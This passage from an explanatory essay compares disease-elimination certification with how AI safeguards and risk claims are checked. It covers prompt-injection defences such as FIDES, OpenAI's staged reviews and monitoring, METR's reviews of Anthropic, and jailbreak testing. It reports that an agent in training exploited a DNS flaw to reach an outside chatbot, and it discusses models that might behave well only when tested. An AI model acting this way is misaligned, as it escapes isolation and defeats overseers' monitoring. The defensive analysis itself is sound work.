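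Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible system called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, and one of them contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to an attacker. FIDES works as follows:

1. It labels each piece of information by how far it can be trusted and who may see it.
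2. When the agent reads an untrusted email, everything it produces from then on counts as untrusted too.
3. Before the agent takes an important action, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. If the rules forbid sending mail to outsiders on the basis of untrusted text, the software blocks the message.

The attacker may fool the language model, but the wording of an attack has no effect on the software that checks the labels. To avoid blocking too much useful work, FIDES can hide untrusted text from the main model. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the text and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.

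With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks and attacks. Attacks succeeded when the rules were absent. The main evidence for the defense is the argument that the software will block a forbidden action however the attacker words the request, since a perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is normally weak evidence. With the rules in force, FIDES also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a model that reasons at greater length.

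That argument also depends on Costa and colleagues' assumption that the user, the language model, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the agent's tools are all trustworthy. Someone must also label information correctly and write rules that cover every dangerous action. If a supplier slips a malicious instruction into a tool's description, the guarantee no longer holds.

Restrictions also make an agent less useful. A customer service agent that can only choose from a short list of safe actions is very hard to misuse, but it cannot handle an unexpected request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. Companies therefore have to choose between a general-purpose agent and one whose limits they can prove.

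Most of these designs protect an honest user from a malicious third party. One of the six from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also guards against a malicious user. If a customer tries to trick a car dealer's chatbot into offering a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the chatbot writes its reply. This works for a narrow task, but it would not stop someone from jailbreaking a general-purpose chatbot to plan a cyberattack, because that chatbot has to read the request to answer it. None of the designs offers a guarantee against reward hacking, in which the model itself causes the problem.

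## How a success is certified, re-checked and kept

When engineers cannot design out a weakness, someone has to keep checking that the defence still works. Health agencies have formal rules for this, which specify how long a disease must be absent before a country can claim success, who examines the evidence, and what would cancel the claim.

### The rules for malaria and measles

WHO certifies a country as malaria-free only after at least three consecutive years without local transmission. Imported cases do not count. The government must also show that its surveillance could find new cases and stop malaria from becoming re-established. Independent experts review the records and visit the country, and WHO's director-general makes the final decision. After certification, the government reports to WHO every year. WHO treats malaria as possibly re-established if one place has at least three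 local cases a year, caused by the same parasite species, for three years in a row.

An alarm set at that threshold would come far too late. Sri Lanka went from 17 cases to more than half a million in six years, so a malaria service has to react to a single local case, long before WHO would reconsider the country's status.

For measles, a country must also go three years without continuous local spread to gain elimination status, but it can lose that status after one year of continuous spread. In the Americas, a commission of outside experts advises the director of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office, who makes the final decision. The experts use case records and laboratory data to check whether one strain has spread continuously for 12 months or longer, according to Inquisitr's *PAHO panel finds US lost measles elimination status, KFF Health News reports* (2026).

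The 12-month limit separates imported outbreaks from established disease. Each measles case takes about two weeks to cause the next, so a year allows about 26 rounds of infection. If each case leads to only 0.8 others on average, the chance that a chain from one imported case lasts that long is at most 0.8²⁶, or about 0.3%. A chain that lasts a year is therefore strong evidence that immunity is too low somewhere. But a country can have many cases and keep its elimination status. The United States counted 1,274 in 2019 and kept its status because its longest outbreak, in New York, ended just short of a year.

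Countries also have to prove that they are looking for cases. WHO expects health workers to investigate and rule out at least two suspected measles cases per 100,000 people each year. Other illnesses also cause fever and a rash, so a country of 50 million should find at least 1,000 patients a year who have something else. If it investigated only 50 patients, its report of no measles is weak evidence that the disease is absent.

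AI companies could borrow this idea by regularly sending known attacks through their safeguards and publishing how many are caught. Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its filters for eleven months and then had to revise an earlier risk rating, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Weekly test attacks through every route to the model might well have exposed the gap much sooner.

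### How Canada and the United States lost their measles status

Canada eliminated measles in 1998. An outbreak that began in October 2024 infected more than 5,000 people, and in November 2025 PAHO concluded that the same strain had been spreading for over a year. Canada lost its elimination status, and so did the Americas as a region, because a region qualifies only if every country in it does.

The United States had held measles elimination status since 2000 but lost it on 17 November 2026, together with Mexico and Bolivia, after one chain of infection had lasted more than a year (EconoTimes' *U.S. Loses Measles Elimination Status After Transmission Exceeds a Year* (2026)). By 12 November, the CDC had counted 5,412 cases that year, the most since 1991. More than 590 people had gone to hospital, and states had reported ten deaths.

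The measles virus did not evolve to escape the vaccine, and two doses still protect about 97% of people. But fewer parents had their children vaccinated. Coverage among American kindergarten children has fallen from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026).

A drop of less than three percentage points can be enough to let measles spread. Suppose that one case would infect 12 others if nobody were immune, which is at the low end of the usual estimates, and that the whole population had the same coverage as these children. Then

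new infections per case = 12 × (1 − 0.97 × coverage)

At 95.2% vaccination coverage, each measles case leads to about 0.92 others and an outbreak dies out, but at 92.4% each case leads to about 1.24 and the outbreak grows. Local differences matter more than the national average because unvaccinated families often live near one another, so measles can spread in one community while the country looks well protected.

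PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, said that elimination is "not a trophy that is won once and placed on a shelf", as quoted in Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026). To regain the status, a country must stop the measles strain from spreading for at least 12 months and give PAHO a plan to correct what went wrong.

PAHO still depends on evidence from the country it is judging. A government that tested fewer patients might find fewer links between outbreaks and keep its status longer. The surveillance requirements reduce the temptation to test less, and a government cannot award itself the status.

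### Tuberculosis in New York City

Stopping tuberculosis control early can be expensive, as it was in New York City. The city's annual cases had fallen to 1,307 by 1978. Federal grants specifically for tuberculosis had ended in 1972, and the city had closed hospital beds and clinics without building the outpatient services meant to replace them.

Tuberculosis cases nearly tripled, to 3,811 in 1992. Budget cuts were one of several causes. HIV made people much more likely to fall ill with the disease, and homelessness and crowded shelters helped it spread. But weak services left many patients unsupervised during a treatment that takes at least six months. Karen Brudney and Jay Dobkin followed 178 patients whom Harlem Hospital discharged on treatment in 1988 and found that 89% did not complete it.

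Interrupted treatment also favoured drug-resistant bacteria. Thomas Frieden and colleagues surveyed the city's patients in April 1991 and found that a third had bacteria resistant to at least one drug, and 19% had bacteria resistant to both of the most important ones.

The city responded with *directly observed therapy*, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. By 1994, more than 1,000 patients were being treated this way. Hospitals also improved their infection control, and the city detained a small number of patients who repeatedly failed to take their medicine. Cases fell by 21% in two years, to 2,995 in 1994, and to below 1,000 in 2006. Cases resistant to both main drugs fell by more than 90% within a decade. Because the city did several things at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from supervised treatment.

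The epidemic is estimated to have cost more than $1 billion. The city's tuberculosis programme had a budget of about $40 million a year by 1994, so that money could have funded it at that level for 25 years. HIV would have caused some of the cost anyway, but the cuts would have cost more than they saved even if they caused only a fraction of it.

### OpenAI's safety cases and staged reviews

AI companies have begun to write down what evidence they need before they continue with a model. In September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI argued that structured safety documents should come before any further advanced training with rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable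 models behave in new ways.

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation, then employees use it for real work, and finally the public gets access. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

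The safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training to make the model behave well. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so isolation offers much less protection. After release, OpenAI also has to stop users who want to do harm, and it investigates suspicious accounts.

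An incident in September tested OpenAI's controls at the research stage. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took 2.5 hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October to find the cause. Staff can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, and the monitors automatically stop a job if they detect internet access.

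OpenAI mostly judges its own evidence. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November 2026 the company announced a larger role for outsiders, with four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assessing its work from inside under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can make it harder for OpenAI to overlook bad evidence, but its leaders still decide whether to release a model.

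### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has published claims about risk precise enough for others to check. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reports a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the claim named two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and specified which future models it would also cover.

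By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its willingness to publish a worse rating is a good sign, because a check is of little use if it can only confirm success.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a safety case breaks a conclusion into smaller claims. The company argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment occurred. Critics can then challenge a specific claim instead of arguing about whether the model is "safe".

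Several supporting claims can still give false confidence if they share an assumption. Suppose a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each independently has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that an AI model recognises tests and behaves well only during them, which would defeat all three protections, the total risk rises to about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

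In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

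METR could agree with the conclusion and still reject the proof, much as a doctor in 1976 could have believed that smallpox was almost gone while knowing that nobody had searched Somalia thoroughly enough. Earlier in the year, METR had similarly found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

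The verdict also covered only models that existed on 15 July, and METR published it 97 days later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. In November, METR researchers reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A safety claim that relies on a model's limited abilities therefore needs a new check whenever a stronger model appears, even if nothing has gone wrong.

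### How independent the checkers are

For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic then gave METR much better access. From October, it let six METR employees use almost the same internal tools as its own risk team, and it gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). With this access, METR reviewed the risks from automated research and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

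Outsiders cannot fully check that judgement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors develop AI faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it could not share. That is better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot examine.

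Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they should not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR's readiness to criticise Anthropic in public is evidence that it does not simply approve what the company wants. But Gyges is right that Anthropic controls METR's access, however well both organisations behave.

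What happens after a bad verdict is also less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow or stop by itself if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule proves badly written, but it also means no finding automatically ends the company's claim.

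### A minimal standard and Amodei's proposals

FAR.AI's comparison of four companies suggests a minimal standard for safeguards. Before release, an outside tester could run a large set of known attacks, and the model would fail if any of them worked as a universal jailbreak. In July, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have failed this test, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed. The tester would have to keep part of the set secret and replace it regularly, or developers could train their filters on those attacks. Passing would still be weak evidence that a model could withstand attackers who adapt.

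A law could require more than this. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

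The table compares these arrangements with the rules for disease.

| Claim | Who checks | When | What ends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country is malaria-free | Independent experts, then WHO | At certification, with yearly reports afterwards | Repeated local transmission over three years |
| A country has eliminated measles | A regional commission, then PAHO's director | Regular reviews | One strain spreading for 12 months |
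| An OpenAI model is ready for its next stage | OpenAI, with outside testers for its most capable models | Before each stage | Evidence that falls short of OpenAI's standard |
| Risk from Anthropic's models is low | Anthropic, with reviews by METR | About every six months in 2026 | Anthropic's decision to change its rating |
| A model meets a minimal standard based on FAR.AI's test | An outside tester | Before release and when the attacks change | One universal jailbreak in the test set |
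| A model is safe enough under Amodei's proposals | Outside testers and the government | During development and before release | A government decision to block it |

Governments have not yet built most of the institutions such a law would need. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for specifying its limits on state law in far more detail than its measurement methods, danger thresholds or assessors. The same gap could weaken Amodei's plan. PAHO can withdraw measles elimination status because experts agree on how to identify a strain and what counts as 12 months of spread, whereas AI testers still disagree about what counts as a universal jailbreak.

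Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Massachusetts may act before Congress does. Its Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House version of the bill does not contain it. Mendelsohn (2026) notes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

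### Rewriting "jailbreaks are solved"

A company can make its claims easier to check even without a law. Take Anthropic's test of the final version of its filters, published in January 2026. A headline might summarise the result as "jailbreaks are solved". A more careful claim would be:

> As of January 2026, testers had spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++. None found a universal jailbreak, a single attack that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, although one attack got answers to at least six. If testers with similar skills kept trying, they would probably need more than 580 hours on average to find one. We make no claim about governments, large automated searches or models outside our control. This claim expires after six months. We will test again sooner if we change the model or its filters, if someone reports a universal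 jailbreak, or if a new kind of attack defeats a similar system.

This version names the system, because a filter's success on one model is little evidence that it would protect another. It also describes the attackers and their effort, because 1,700 hours of effort might be reassuring about amateurs but not about a foreign intelligence service. Finally, it includes the attack that partly succeeded, which the phrase "no universal jailbreak" would leave out.

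The expiry date limits how long people can rely on an old result, but if a new attack appears at a random time between two tests six months apart, it goes unnoticed for three months on average. The other conditions allow a faster response. Outsiders can often observe the events that trigger them, so the company cannot quietly decide that a new test is unnecessary.

The claim would have lasted about a month rather than six, because AISI's automated attack would have triggered a new test in February 2026. From then on, nobody could have cited the January result as evidence about the current danger.

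Companies already have partial versions of such conditions. Under EU rules, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and must revise them if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk (Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*). OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" in cybersecurity in seven months, so six months is a long time to wait, and the conditions that require a revision matter more than the schedule.

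### What permanent vigilance costs

Checking takes money and computing power that a company could use elsewhere. OpenAI's stricter controls require about 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Pauses also take time, and a company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors. This is a strong argument for applying the same requirements to every leading developer.

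People find it hardest to justify spending on prevention when nothing is going wrong. Cohen and colleagues describe how donors phased out malaria aid to Thailand in 1970, after the share of blood tests that found parasites had fallen to 1.7%. Within six years, that share had risen to 8%.

More alarms do not always make a system safer, because tired reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a monitor flags every dangerous action but raises so many false alarms that reviewers recognise only 60% of the dangerous actions. A less sensitive monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions but leaves reviewers enough time to recognise 95% of those it flags. Reviewers using the second monitor therefore recognise 85.5% of all dangerous actions, compared with 60% using the first. A company should measure how often its staff respond correctly as well as how much its software detects.

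Keeping a problem under control can take less effort over time. Sri Lanka eventually sprayed only the places at greatest risk, and an AI company could likewise check low-risk uses less often once it has good evidence about them. It should cut back in small steps and keep sending test attacks, so that it can restore the checks if fewer attacks get caught. Countries could not so easily reverse their withdrawal of the type 2 polio vaccine, because the vaccine they needed to stop outbreaks could start new ones.

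Refusing ever to call a problem solved also does harm. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, American doctors reported about 500,000 cases a year. The 5,412 cases counted by mid-November 2026 are about 1% of that. The United States has lost measles elimination but kept most of its control over the disease. Someone who hears only that measles is "back" might wrongly conclude that vaccination has failed.

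The same is true of AI safeguards. If critics describe every model as unsafe because experts can still jailbreak it, a company gets no credit for making universal jailbreaks a hundred times harder to find. Customers then have less reason to choose the better-protected model, and its competitors have less reason to catch up.
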